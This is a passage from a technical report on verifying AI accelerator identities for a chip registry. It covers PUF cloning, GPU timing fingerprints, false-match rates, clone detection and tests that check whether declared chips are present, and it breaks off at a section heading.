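An SRAM PUF has no comparable formula to learn, because each cell settles almost independently of its neighbours. An attacker must read the cells, but can then copy them one at a time. In *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions*, Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) did this by using a focused ion beam to alter a second chip's circuits so that it gave the same response as the first.

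The researchers attacked their own test design rather than a commercial security product. *Physical and Mechatronic Security, Technologies and Future Trends for Vehicular Environment* (2018), which appears to describe this experiment, reports about twenty hours of laboratory time for the first clone and less than three for each later one. At three hours each, 1,000 clones would take about four months of continuous work at one bench. Cloning an accelerator could take much longer, because its memory cells are smaller and the attacker would first have to find the right ones.

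The clone does not have to be perfect if the verifier uses a threshold. In the 256-bit example, a copy with 40 cells still wrong would show about 49 differences on average, including noise, so it would nearly always pass a threshold of 60. Two unrelated chips agree on about half their cells, so the attacker would need to change only about 88 cells to make this copy.

A registry would rarely encounter a physical clone of this kind. When a chip signs remotely, the verifier sees only the signature, so an attacker who has read the memory cells can calculate the key and use it on any computer. A physical clone helps the attacker only if an inspector measures the cells directly.

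An attacker can sometimes read the cells without opening the chip, because SRAM keeps traces of its contents for a short time after the power goes off. Oren, Sadeghi and Wachsmann (2013) used this effect to clone SRAM PUFs and tested their method on two implementations.

Supporters of PUFs argue that tampering destroys the response. *TREVERSE* (2018), which proposes a PUF authentication method, says that PUFs inherently resist invasive attacks better than stored keys do, and that tampering can destroy a PUF. That may be true of some designs. In a coating PUF, for example, the response depends on a protective layer over the chip, so cutting through the layer changes the response.

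Evidence on SRAM PUFs, by contrast, suggests that they can fail to reveal tampering. In their 2014 review, *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions*, Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues report that an attacker can remove as much as 99 per cent of a chip's thickness without changing the response. They describe tamper evidence as "generally assumed and seldom verified". They say it is hard to achieve because manufacturers want a PUF that gives the same response despite changes in temperature and voltage, and a circuit that tolerates those changes may also tolerate an attack.

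### What happens after the key is rebuilt

A PUF protects a key best while the chip is off. An owner can switch the chip on and attack the key once the PUF has rebuilt it, as with other keys that disappear without power.

Helfmeier and colleagues therefore conclude in their review that an attacker who can probe the inside of a chip may bypass the PUF completely. *Feasibly clonable functions* (2013) similarly concluded that using an SRAM PUF to hold a key is only marginally more secure than conventional storage. In the earlier cost formula, a PUF raises the cost of each extraction only if reading the stored key was the attacker's cheapest method.

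A leaked key may also expose the PUF response. In the five-cell example, anyone who learned that the key bit was 1 could combine 11111 with the public helper data, 10010, to recover the response, 01101. The owner could not make a safe new key from the same cells, because the attacker would know their startup values. A design can avoid this by keeping the corrected code internal and using only a hash of it as the key. A leaked key would then reveal neither the code nor the response, and the chip could make a different key from the same cells.

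At the factory, a PUF avoids the risks of key injection and of a faulty random number generator on the chip. But factory staff can still copy the identity if they can read the raw response during testing. The manufacturer should therefore have the chip create its helper data internally, then permanently disable access to the raw response.

### Chips that share a fingerprint

Strong PUFs usually require a verifier to store secret responses. Researchers at MIT have tried to avoid this by making two chips with the same fingerprint, so that each can check the other directly. Lee, Jung and colleagues presented the method in *Self-Programmable Twin PUFs Via Photovoltaic Energy Harvesting During The Pre-Wafer-Dicing Stage* at a chip design conference in February 2026.

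Before cutting the wafer into chips, the researchers built linked transistors on both sides of the line between two neighbouring chips, according to MIT News' *Chip-processing method could assist cryptography schemes to keep data secure*. They shone an LED on the wafer to create a high voltage, which broke down some transistors. Random manufacturing differences determined which failed first, but the links made the results match on both sides. When the researchers cut along the line, each chip kept one copy of the pattern. In a prototype pair, the patterns matched with more than 98 per cent reliability.

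The intended uses are small devices that always work together, such as a sensor pill and the patch that receives its signals. Ruonan Han, one of the senior researchers, calls the work "a preliminary trial".

Using pairs of chips that can give the same answer would not suit an accelerator registry well, because a registry is meant to prevent exactly that. An inspector could hold one chip of each pair as a token for checking the other, but 10,000 accelerators would require 10,000 tokens, and nobody could replace a lost one. A registry that uses public keys also has less need of the method, because it doesn't store the chips' secrets.

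### Memory PUFs in ordinary processors

Processors contain large amounts of SRAM, so a registry might hope to use software to read a fingerprint from existing chips. Van Aubel and colleagues tried this on CPUs and GPUs whose manufacturers did not advertise a PUF.

They had no success with the CPUs. On an AMD E350, they looked for start-up values in registers, the small stores that hold data during calculations. They tried first after the operating system had started loading, then in the program that loads it, and finally in the firmware that runs before both. At that earliest stage, the registers they read contained only zeros. The cache, a larger store of fast memory, contained zeros and data left by the start-up software. According to AMD's manuals, the processor clears its registers at power-on. The cells still have individual start-up values, but software cannot read them.

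The GTX 295 was more promising. The researchers read about 491,000 bytes of SRAM on each of 17 graphics processors and found patterns good enough to tell the processors apart. But after they upgraded Nvidia's driver, much of the memory was clear before they could read it. They could not get start-up values from a newer Nvidia card or from cards made by ATI, another GPU maker.

Manufacturers have good reason to clear this memory, because leftover data can reveal one program's secrets to another. Van Aubel and colleagues warn that even where the values remain readable, an attacker with full control of the computer could read them and impersonate the machine. An accelerator's owner normally has that control. The researchers suggest that manufacturers add an instruction that uses the PUF without letting its data leave the chip. A registry therefore can't count on adding a memory PUF to existing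 accelerators through software. It would have to use other fingerprints, such as the timing differences discussed in the next section.

Some commercial chips have built-in PUFs. Helfmeier and colleagues cite 2013 announcements by NXP, for its SmartMX2 smart-card chips, and by Microsemi, for security products aimed at governments. Both companies chose SRAM PUFs, but none of these products is an AI accelerator.

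The H100 does not appear to get its identity from a PUF, since the device identity key is stored in fuses in Gu and colleagues' reconstruction. It is unclear whether any other AI accelerator uses one. A registry should ask each manufacturer how the chip gets its identity key, because "unique to each device" could describe a PUF, a random number generated on the chip, or a key that a factory machine wrote into fuses.

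## Fingerprinting accelerators that are already in use

GPUs of the same model differ slightly in how fast their parts respond, and a program that times a GPU's work precisely enough may recognise an individual chip. This method does not require reading the start-up values of memory cells, which software cannot do on most existing GPUs. It also needs no key, certificate or extra circuit, so it could identify an A100, which Nvidia's tool cannot attest, and provide a second check on a newer chip whose key somebody may have copied.

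Some fingerprints identify only the model of a GPU. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses tiny rounding differences in arithmetic as a fingerprint, but every GPU of a given model rounds the same way, so an owner could swap one H100 for another without changing the result.

### The first GPU fingerprints

*A Hardware Fingerprint Using GPU Core Frequency Variations* (Li, Fu and Luo, 2015), from the University of Kansas and the University of Houston, proposes fingerprinting a GPU by measuring the speeds of its cores, which are small arithmetic units. In preliminary experiments, the fastest core on a chip ran up to 2.2 times as fast as the slowest. The scheme would select 128 of the 2,880 cores on an Nvidia chip and sort each into one of four equally likely speed ranges. Each range stands for two bits, so the 128 cores give a 256-bit fingerprint.

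The manufacturer would have to build a timing circuit into the cores, so the scheme cannot help with chips already in use. Its designers warned of two problems that also affect later methods. Cores slow down with wear, which can change the fingerprint, and anyone who obtains a fixed fingerprint can store it in another device, which can then impersonate the original.

Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2022), in *DRAWNAPART*, showed that ordinary software could take the measurements needed to fingerprint a GPU. They wanted to warn people that websites could track visitors this way. Their program runs in a web browser and gives one part of the GPU a slow calculation and the other parts trivial ones, so the whole job takes about as long as the slow calculation. The program repeats the job with the slow calculation on different parts and records the times. A classifier then compares these times with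 earlier ones from known devices.

In the laboratory, the researchers tested 88 devices of nine types. At best, they correctly identified ten computers with Nvidia GTX 1650 cards 95.8 per cent of the time, and 23 computers with one type of Intel graphics 63.7 per cent of the time. When they swapped the processors of two computers, including the built-in graphics, the fingerprints moved with the processors. Swapping the hard drives did not move the fingerprints. This is encouraging for a registry because it means the program was measuring the chip rather than the rest of the computer.

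Accuracy was much lower outside the laboratory, where the researchers collected fingerprints from 2,550 volunteers' devices. In one test of about 2,000 devices, with ten earlier sets of measurements from each, they picked the right device 9.2 per cent of the time, compared with 0.05 per cent for random guessing. An advertiser can combine the fingerprint with other identifying information, but it is too inaccurate for a registry to use alone.

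Later methods make parts of the GPU compete. In a prototype by Laor and colleagues, each part tries to take a lock that only one can hold at a time, and the program records the order in which they succeed. The prototype identified ten Intel machines with 98 per cent accuracy in 150 milliseconds. *LockedApart* (Laor and Oren, 2025) tested a similar race on six computers with GTX 1650 cards. This version was 16 times faster than the 2022 method and up to 1.5 times as accurate, though all the plotted accuracies are below 70 per cent.

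In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*, Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz (2025) replaced the lock with a shared counter. They picked the correct device from a pool of 500 with 70 per cent accuracy.

### A race on 24 H200s

Tee and Happel adapted the counter race for AI accelerators. Nvidia GPUs run programs side by side on blocks of circuitry called streaming multiprocessors, of which an H200 has 132. In Tee and Happel's program, one thread (a single sequence of instructions) on each multiprocessor tries to read a shared counter and add one to it. The first thread to arrive reads 0, the second reads 1, and so on. The program repeats the race over many rounds, sometimes making all the multiprocessors wait for one another, and joins the results into one long list.

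The registry sends a seed, a number that determines, for each round, which thread races on each multiprocessor and how long it waits before starting. A different seed gives a different race, so an owner cannot answer with a stored result from an earlier one.

Tee and Happel compare two fingerprints by adding up the absolute differences at each position in the list. For example, the distance between the readings (3, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 4) is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. They needed no machine learning to classify the readings.

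They rented 24 H200s from a cloud marketplace and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, making 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the enrolled record and the other two as later readings. They then matched each later reading to the closest enrolled fingerprint, and repeated this for the different ways of dividing the ten runs.

A single reading identified the correct GPU 98.8 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 97.3 to 99.5 per cent). Taking two readings and using the closer match identified every GPU correctly (95 per cent confidence interval 98.5 to 100 per cent). In a separate test of 8 GPUs with 16 seeds, fingerprints from different seeds differed clearly.

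The intervals are about what a standard calculation gives for 480 independent readings and 240 independent pairs, but all the readings came from the same 24 GPUs. The intervals therefore indicate how reliably repeated readings identify those 24, and are of little use for estimating how often a new H200 would resemble one of them.

The test also always picked the nearest of 24 known GPUs, so it would have matched even an unregistered H200 to one of them. A registry would need to reject readings beyond some maximum distance. Readings from the same GPU were usually close together but occasionally far apart, so a limit that accepts nearly all genuine readings might also accept some from substitutes. Tee and Happel do not report a false-match rate for any such limit.

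### Timing maps of the L40

A GPU's multiprocessors share a fast memory, the L2 cache, which is divided into slices. A multiprocessor reaches some slices sooner than others. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) maps these delays on the L40, a data-centre GPU from the generation that Nvidia sold alongside Hopper. Only one multiprocessor read from the cache at a time, so the others could not slow it down.

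On the first L40, a read took between 222 and 339 clock cycles, depending on which of the 142 multiprocessors made it and which part of the cache it reached. The delay for a given combination typically varied by less than 0.01 cycles between repetitions.

A second L40 had almost the same average delay (277.8 cycles, compared with 277.5) but a different pattern. The correlation between the two maps was 0.63, where 1 would mean the patterns rose and fell together exactly. A classifier told the two cards apart every time, even after the researchers removed the difference in average delay.

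Two cards are enough to show that GPUs of one model can differ, but not to show how often two would look alike. The cards also ran different drivers, and Alpay and Başaran report no comparison with both on the same driver, so the driver may account for some of the difference. They think the most likely explanation is manufacturing variation and the positions of the disabled multiprocessors. Nvidia enables 142 of the 144 multiprocessors on the L40's die.

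### Timing maps of Blackwell chips

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, used the same kind of measurement on several rented GPUs, including three from the Blackwell generation: an RTX 5090, an RTX PRO 6000 and a B200. They kept the RTX 5090 fully busy for six hours and measured it about once a minute. The typical variation was 0.09 cycles, and every map correlated above 0.999 with the first.

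Alpay and Alpay also report 100 per cent accuracy in separating "distinct Blackwell dies", but the two chips in that test were the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000. These are different products, with 170 and 188 multiprocessors, so an inspector could tell them apart by counting multiprocessors. They acknowledge that the test does not show that the method can separate two chips of the same model.

Researchers tested whether timing reveals the structure of the B200's package. The chip's 148 multiprocessors fell into two groups of 74, and reading memory attached to the other die took about 30 cycles longer. This pattern could help an inspector recognise a B200, but presumably every working B200 has it.

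### False matches in a large registry

A registry can use a chip's fingerprint to check a claim or search for a match. In a check, the owner claims that the chip belongs to a particular entry, and the registry compares the chip's fingerprint with that entry alone. In a search, an inspector has a chip with no reliable label, perhaps from a seized shipment, and compares its fingerprint with every entry.

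If two different chips of the same model match by chance with probability p, the expected number of false matches in K comparisons is Kp. The table uses p values of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million. The registry would reach the lower value by requiring a match on two independent fingerprints, each with a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Comparison | Number of comparisons | False matches at 1 in 10,000 | False matches at 1 in 100 million |
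|---|---|---|---|
| One random substitute against one entry | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| 50,000 spare chips against one entry | 50,000 | 5 | 0.0005 |
| One seized chip against a million entries | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| All 10,000 chips at a site against one another | About 50 million | About 5,000 | About 0.5 |

A random substitute would almost certainly fail a check at the higher rate, but an owner with 50,000 spare chips can look for one that passes. On average, five of them will pass for any given entry, and there is a 99.3 per cent chance that at least one will. Substituting an equally good accelerator gains him little, but he might use a spare with failed memory or damaged links that can still run the fingerprint program.

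The case in the last row may be more useful to him because it requires no spare chips. If two registered chips match, he can remove one and use the other to respond for both, unless the registry challenges both entries at the same time.

The owner can exploit a false match only if he finds it before the registry sends its challenge. If two chips resemble each other on one seed but not on the next, he cannot tell which spare will pass on a seed he has never seen. A resemblance that holds across seeds is more dangerous, because he can find it by testing his own seeds, and the spare will pass later challenges too.

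Two L40s could have a lasting resemblance if the same two of their 144 multiprocessors were switched off. There are 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 possible pairs. If the fingerprint depended only on which pair was off, and every pair were equally likely, two L40s would match about once in 10,000 comparisons, and a million L40s would include an average of nearly 100 with each pattern. If the manufacturer could switch off only neighbouring pairs, there would be 72 patterns. Using more seeds would not distinguish chips with the same pattern. The registry's operators need to know how much of the fingerprint comes from finer manufacturing differences.

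Existing tests are too small to establish even the higher rate in the table. Tee and Happel's 24 GPUs form 276 pairs. If a test finds no matches in 276 independent comparisons, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 90 at 95 per cent confidence. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 comparisons without a match. About 250 GPUs would provide that many pairs, but a careful test would use more because pairs that share a GPU are not fully independent.

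Tee and Happel expect to need more readings per chip as the registry grows. Using the better of two readings reduces mistakes with genuine chips, but it also gives a substitute two chances to pass, which could nearly double the false-match rate.

### A stock of seeds

As with a strong PUF, the registry must record each chip's answers in advance, keep them secret and use each seed only once. Tee and Happel's test used eight runs of about 2.9 seconds each, so recording a chip's answer to one seed in the same way would take about 23 seconds. Weekly checks for five years would use 260 seeds, which would take about 1 hour 40 minutes per chip to record. Recording enough seeds for daily checks would take nearly 12 hours. A factory could measure many chips at once, but the measurements would still occupy test equipment and delay delivery.

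Tee and Happel propose taking these measurements before sale. For a chip already in use, an inspector would have to record the seeds at the owner's site or in a laboratory. An owner who ran the enrolment himself could present any GPU of the right model. Even a supervised enrolment can show only that later answers come from the chip present that day, not whether someone had swapped the chip earlier.

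The number of possible seeds must also be large. Trying all 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds would take one GPU about 395 years, but an owner might learn to predict the answers without trying them all.

### Timing a 2.9-second measurement

Tee and Happel want the registry to time the reply as well, to limit how far away the chip can be. As with a signed reply, each millisecond of uncertainty allows a relay of about 100 km through fibre. If the program's running time varies by 1 per cent, the uncertainty is

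2,900 ms × 0.01 = 29 ms,

which leaves room for about 2,900 km of relay. To bring this down to 100 km, the registry would need to predict the running time to within about 0.03 per cent, before allowing for network delays. Tee and Happel give the typical running time but not how much it varies.

An owner might also make the program run faster by rewriting it or raising the GPU's clock speed. A 7 per cent gain would save 203 ms, enough to hide the delay from a relay to almost anywhere on Earth. Changing the clock speed might change the fingerprint, but testing is needed to find out by how much.

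A shorter measurement would help. At 150 ms, the time Laor and colleagues' prototype took, 1 per cent variation allows only about 150 km. A registry could perhaps also split the long measurement into many short races, each with its own seed and time limit, if the combined races still gave an accurate fingerprint.

Alpay and Alpay measure location separately from the fingerprint. They used 168 internet probes to place the rented B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre, and argue that the fingerprint prevents another machine from answering in its place. But the probes timed replies from a network port on the server, not from the GPU, so an owner could leave a small server at the declared site to answer the probes and fetch the timing map from the real GPU elsewhere. The certificate links the two results with hashes, which reveal later changes but do not prove that both results came from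 the same machine. Alpay and Alpay limit their claim to "cooperative hosts", and a registry cannot assume that every owner will cooperate.

### Heat, ageing and software updates

The registry has to recognise a chip after years of use, but Tee and Happel have not yet tested whether their fingerprints survive transport, restarts or changes in temperature. If the 98.8 per cent result held at a site with 10,000 accelerators, each round of checks would produce about 120 false alarms. Even for the 100 per cent result, the confidence interval allows for as many as 150 false alarms per round.

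Restarts are a known problem for the older method. Laor and colleagues identified one group of ten Intel machines with up to 93 per cent accuracy, but with only 50.3 per cent after a restart. Some machines kept a stable fingerprint, while others had a different one after every restart. A registry could find the chips with unstable fingerprints by taking enrolment readings across several restarts, though enrolment would take longer.

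Software updates can have a similar effect. Laor and colleagues' classifier was about 90 per cent accurate across minor versions of the Chrome browser but only about 60 per cent accurate after a major update. Training it on several versions restored its accuracy to about 90 per cent. Programs for data-centre GPUs depend on Nvidia's driver rather than a browser, so a registry should expect some driver updates to require new measurements.

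An owner could swap a chip during an update and blame the new driver for the changed fingerprint. To prevent this, an inspector could start the server from his own disk, with the driver version used at enrolment. He could also measure the chip before and after the update in one visit.

The evidence on temperature is more encouraging but limited. Laor and colleagues found no effect between 26.4 and 37 °C. The L40 reached 63 °C during an hour at full load, and its average delay for each multiprocessor stayed almost unchanged, but finer details did change. Alpay and Başaran trained a classifier on the idle card to tell which multiprocessor had made a measurement. Under load, it was right only 8.5 per cent of the time, compared with 91.4 per cent after training under load. The registry should therefore check a chip under the same load as at enrolment, or record both conditions.

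None of these tests covers the full working life of an accelerator. Hohentanner and colleagues analysed more than two million fingerprints and found that accuracy stayed stable under various device conditions, which suggests that frequent failure is not inevitable. In a 24-day test by Laor and colleagues, accuracy fell slightly in Chrome and stayed steady in Firefox. To allow for slow changes in a chip's fingerprint, the registry could update its record after each successful check. It should also keep the original record and limit the total change from it, since an owner might otherwise swap the chip repeatedly, each time for one slightly different from the last.

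### Imitating a chip

The owner controls the server that returns the fingerprint, so he can send saved or made-up numbers instead of a new measurement from the GPU. A fixed timing map is easy to fake this way. Alpay and Başaran's map of the L40 has about 36,000 values, one for each combination of 142 multiprocessors and 256 cache locations. An owner could save the whole map before selling the card. He could also use Alpay and Başaran's simplified model, which reproduces 98 per cent of the variation from about 800 numbers.

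Seeds make imitation harder because the owner does not know in advance which answer he will need. But he can run the program on his own chip about 200,000 times in a week, using seeds he chooses, and train a model on the results. Rührmair and colleagues did this with simulated strong PUFs. The counter race is probably more complicated than the circuits they modelled, so it may take more data to learn.

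Part of the answer may also be the same on every H200, because the seed sets the same delays on each. An owner with another H200 could run the new seed on it to get this shared part, then use the model to add only what is specific to the missing chip. If that specific part depends on a few stable delays, as on the L40, the model could be simple. The model also wouldn't have to be exact, since the registry must allow for noise in honest readings.

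Tee and Happel recognise that the scheme fails if an adversary can simulate a chip well enough within the time limit. They call for repeated attempts to break the scheme, with help from people who know the GPU's internal design. They developed the program largely by trial and error, because Nvidia does not publish enough detail to explain exactly why it works. This makes it hard to show that no shorter calculation gives the same answers.

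The proposed safeguard is to develop many different fingerprint functions. Even if an owner could imitate a chip's responses to all the known functions, the registry might send a new one in the next challenge. If he had already sold the chip, he could no longer measure its response to the new function.

For this to work, the registry must record each chip's answers to the reserve functions at enrolment without letting the owner see the functions. That is possible at a factory or in an inspector's laboratory, but not on a server that the owner controls. Ten reserve functions with five seeds each would add about 19 minutes per chip if each run took as long as the present one. After the registry sends a function to an owner, he can copy and study it, so the registry can use each function as a surprise only once.

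Reserve functions do not stop a relay to a registered GPU that is still running elsewhere. Only a tight time limit or a site inspection could expose such a relay.

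## Detecting one identity on several chips

An owner can hide an unregistered accelerator by giving it a copy of a registered chip's identity, so that it passes if an inspector or buyer challenges it. The owner then has more accelerators than registry entries. An owner who moves or sells a registered accelerator can also hide its absence by leaving a copy of its key on an ordinary server, which answers the registry in the accelerator's place. The declared site then has fewer accelerators than registry entries.

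| Test | Extra accelerator with a registered identity | Copied key covering for a missing accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing records of past contacts | Works if both copies contact the registry | Works only if the missing accelerator also contacts the registry |
| Making all declared chips work at once | Fails, because the declared site is complete | Works if the owner cannot borrow enough capacity |
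| Reading identities from chips on site | Works if inspectors can reach both copies | Reveals an empty slot, unless a dummy or a cheaper chip fills it |

### The same chip in two places

If a chip identity is used to sign one challenge in Singapore and a second in Frankfurt three hours later, a single chip would have had to travel at more than 3,000 km/h. A registry that logs the time and place of each contact can therefore detect that two devices hold the same key.

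When the location comes from reply times, the registry must allow for the uncertainty. Suppose two landmarks are d km apart, and the replies place the signing device within D₁ km of one and D₂ km of the other. Between the replies, a single device would have had to travel at least

d − D₁ − D₂ km.

With landmarks 2,000 km apart and a reply after 5 ms at each, D₁ and D₂ are both 500 km, so the replies came from places at least 1,000 km apart. If they came a minute apart, two devices must have sent them. A relay cannot cause a false alarm, because it only makes replies slower. Since accelerators normally stay in one rack for years, the registry can also use a stricter rule and treat any contact from far outside the declared site as suspicious unless the owner has reported a move.

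Sensor networks have a similar problem. They consist of hundreds or thousands of cheap radio sensors spread over a wide area, and an attacker can take one, copy its keys and plant clones of the sensor elsewhere. Parno, Perrig and Gligor (2005), in *Distributed Detection of Node Replication Attacks in Sensor Networks*, point out that a central station, which corresponds to the registry here, will find every clone if every sensor reports its neighbours' positions and all the reports arrive.

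Parno and colleagues wanted to avoid a central station because an enemy could capture it or block its communications. In one of their schemes, each sensor signs a statement of its position, and its neighbours forward the statement to randomly chosen witnesses. A witness that receives two positions for the same identity has proof of a copy. In a network of 10,000 sensors with 100 witnesses for each position, the chance that the original and a copy have no witness in common is about

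(1 − 100/10,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The network would therefore detect a single copy about 63 per cent of the time. With two copies, the rate is over 95 per cent. Both figures are calculated for one round, and repeating the procedure would raise them. Governments that refused to share a full log of their chips might accept a similar procedure, because each would disclose only a random part of its log.

These rates apply when every copy has at least one honest neighbour to report its position. An enemy who captures two sensors can hide a copy of each behind the other, so that each copy is in contact only with a sensor he controls. Parno and colleagues address this by having other sensors request a sensor's position directly when they see a lot of traffic from it but few statements of where it is. That may not help a registry, because an accelerator in a secret building need not send traffic to anyone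 but its owner.

### Counters and renewed secrets

A registry can also detect copies without knowing where they are. Each chip could count the challenges it signs and include the count in each signature. If the real chip signs number 41 and a copy later signs number 41, either two devices are counting separately or somebody has restored an old state.

If the chip also signs challenges for others, such as cloud tenants, the registry has to accept gaps in the count, which can let a copy go undetected. Suppose the registry last received number 42 and the real chip has since signed 500 challenges for tenants. A copy can sign number 43 without causing a conflict, because the real chip's next answer to the registry will be 543 or higher. A separate count for the registry's challenges would prevent this, but the copy's operator could still guess the next number and pass until the real chip answered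 again.

A random secret that changes at each contact is harder to guess. *Securing RFID systems by detecting tag cloning* (Lehtonen, Ostojic and colleagues, 2009) studies this method for the cheap radio tags that companies attach to goods. Whenever a reader scans a tag, a central computer checks the random number stored on it and writes a new one. If the real tag is scanned first, the copy still holds the old number and triggers an alarm at its first scan. If the copy is scanned first, it passes and receives the new number, and the real tag triggers the alarm at its next scan. If nobody scans the real tag again, the copy goes unnoticed.

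The estimates of how often each case would occur come from a log of people entering parts of a building with proximity cards. The system would eventually detect an estimated 99.15 per cent of copies, based on the chance that a card would appear again in the log. A copy would raise an alarm at its first use 41 per cent of the time if the thief used it two hours after copying the card, and 72 per cent after 24 hours. An earlier system that looked for unusual patterns in the same data caught 76 per cent of simulated copies, with an 8 per cent false-alarm rate.

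The 99.15 per cent figure assumes that the thief doesn't choose when to strike. Lehtonen and colleagues acknowledge that a real thief who knew the system would wait until the genuine tag had made its last contact. They recommend marking tags that have left the system, so that any later use raises an alarm. A registry would need to do the same for accelerators that owners report as scrapped.

A registry can choose how often it contacts each chip. If it renews each chip's secret every seven days and a thief copies one at a random moment, a copy that appears two days later has a two-in-seven chance of failing immediately. A copy that appears after a week or more always fails. If the copy passes, the real chip will fail at its next scheduled contact.

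An alarm doesn't show which device is genuine, so someone has to find and examine both. It does narrow down when the identity was copied, because the outdated secret was valid only between two known contacts. A lost message can also leave a genuine chip with an old secret, so the registry should keep the previous secret until the chip confirms that it has stored the new one.

The chip must store the secret where its owner cannot read it, which may rule out some existing accelerators. The chip and the registry should agree on each new secret using temporary keys that both delete afterwards. If the registry instead encrypted the secret with the chip's permanent public key, anyone who had extracted the matching private key could decrypt it and keep a cloned chip up to date.

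### When one device gives every answer

These checks all depend on two devices contradicting each other. An owner can avoid a contradiction by sending every challenge to one device. The server with 1,000 stolen keys described earlier can also store the count and current secret for each key. Each identity then appears in only one place, with a rising count and the correct secret. The real accelerators have outdated secrets, but this goes undetected because they never contact the registry.

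An owner can hide extra accelerators in the same way, by having the declared site answer every challenge and the secret site answer none. Zanetti, Capkun and Juels describe a similar weakness in supply chains, where radio tags often pass through "blind zones" without readers and criminals can introduce goods with cloned tags unnoticed. Chips in a secret data centre are in such a zone permanently.

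Records are more useful when the people holding the copies do not cooperate. A dealer who sells ten accelerators under one genuine identity cannot easily stop all ten buyers from contacting the registry, and the second buyer to do so may trigger an alarm.

### Making every declared chip work at once

A single server with copied keys can sign for 1,000 accelerators, but it cannot do their computing. Douceur argues in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that unfamiliar remote machines can directly prove they are separate only by performing a task that one machine could not. He was writing about networks with no central authority to certify identities. A registry has such an authority, but his argument still applies once an owner has copied the keys.

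Suppose the registry gives each of N declared chips a different task that fully occupies it for T seconds. If only M chips are present, they must share all the work, which takes at least

NT / M seconds.

If 1,000 chips are declared but only 600 are present, and each declared chip is given a 60-second task, the 600 chips need at least 60,000 / 600 = 100 seconds to finish all the tasks. If the owner cannot move a half-finished task to another chip, 600 tasks finish after 60 seconds and the other 400 after 120.

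Honest chips vary a little in speed, so the registry has to allow some extra time. If it sets the limit at 66 seconds, an owner who can divide the work perfectly needs only 910 chips to pass, so 90 could be missing.

The tasks must also run at the same time. If the registry tested the chips in groups of 100, the same 100 chips could run every group's tasks, using different keys each time. Douceur proves that one machine can present an unlimited number of identities to a verifier that checks them one after another.

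*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* describes four tasks that a registry might use, with experiments on the H100 and on Nvidia's T4, a smaller and older data-centre GPU. To see whether they could tell from outside that a GPU was busy with other work, the researchers ran a language model on it alongside the tasks. The tasks took longer, and larger models generally caused longer delays. The tasks could therefore also reveal a chip that is present but secretly busy.

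In one task, the GPU searches for an input whose hash meets a target. The time this takes depends on luck. If the average were 60 seconds, the slowest of 1,000 honest chips would typically need about seven and a half minutes, so the registry could not set a useful time limit for a single round.

Another task is a chain of calculations that the GPU has to do in order. The time it takes is much more predictable, but one chain uses only a small part of a GPU, and the researchers ran 256 chains at once on a T4. A registry would have to send enough chains to fill the chip, or one accelerator could answer for several chips.

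Large matrix multiplications, the main work in training and running AI models, are a better way to fill the chip. The experiments used them in a search that also depends on luck, but a registry could set a fixed number of multiplications instead. The registry can check an answer without repeating the calculation. To test whether A × B = C, it picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr, allowing for small rounding differences. In exact arithmetic, one comparison misses a wrong answer at most half the time, and five all miss it at most once in 32. For the 32,768-wide matrices in the experiments, five comparisons take about one two-thousandth of the arithmetic of the full product.

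### Testing memory instead of speed

The remaining task tests the GPU's memory. The GPU stores a large block of random data that it cannot compress. At unpredictable times, the verifier asks for a hash that requires the GPU to read scattered parts of the block. With a 60 GB block on an H100, the response took over 350 ms longer when the data was in the server's main memory instead of the GPU's own. Running a 72-billion-parameter language model on the same GPU pushed part of the block into main memory and visibly slowed the hash responses.

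If 1,000 declared H100s each had to hold a different 60 GB block, the blocks would take up 60 TB of GPU memory. An owner with 600 H100s of 80 GB each has 48 TB. He would need at least 750 chips to hold all the blocks, even if he could split them perfectly among the chips.

The researchers do not report how often the test would wrongly flag an honest operator or miss a cheat. They leave time limits for each type of hardware to future work. The large gap on the H100 is encouraging, but it was measured by comparing two types of memory, not by running the test against an owner trying to defeat it.

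### Borrowed chips and faster chips

An owner needs the missing capacity only while the test lasts. He could borrow 400 accelerators from another site, rent them from a cloud company, or interrupt the work of the 400 he moved. A 60-second task is long enough to send data abroad and return the answer. The test therefore measures how many accelerators an owner can use at that moment, wherever they are. It works best when he has sold the missing ones and cannot get them back.

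The memory test does not establish a chip's location either. If the registry set its limit halfway through the 350 ms gap, an owner would have 175 ms to spare, enough to relay the test through 17,500 km of fibre. The researchers accept that one GPU may answer for another of the same model, because they wanted only to rule out different hardware.

Testing all declared sites at once would stop an owner from borrowing capacity between them. Frequent surprise tests would also disrupt work at secret sites if their accelerators had to help the declared sites pass. Douceur notes that storage tests can continue for as long as the verifier keeps asking for pieces of the data, so the owner would have to borrow the capacity for the whole period. But an honest machine could not use that storage for other work during the test either.

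Sensors at the declared site could help show that the work was done there. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current a GPU drew and compared it with recordings of the declared work. This monitor detected all 188 episodes in which prohibited training alternated with declared inference (running a finished model), with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

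A similar sensor might show whether each local GPU drew the expected current during a registry test, although Kimpson was looking for hidden training rather than missing chips. At the same false-alarm rate, 1,000 monitors would raise about two false alarms during a one-minute test, which inspectors could probably handle. Inspectors would also have to supervise the reference recordings, because Kimpson found that if the operator ran training during the recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work.

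An owner could also pass the test by using faster chips. In Douceur's analysis, a machine with ρ times the resources of the weakest acceptable machine can present ρ identities, so 500 chips could replace 1,000 declared ones if they were twice as fast. Rounding differences between GPU models offer a partial defence. The telemetry researchers use them to alter the data in the memory test, so a different model would tend to give a wrong answer or need extra time to produce the right one. They do not claim that this ties the answer securely to the model.

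### What the tests cost an honest operator

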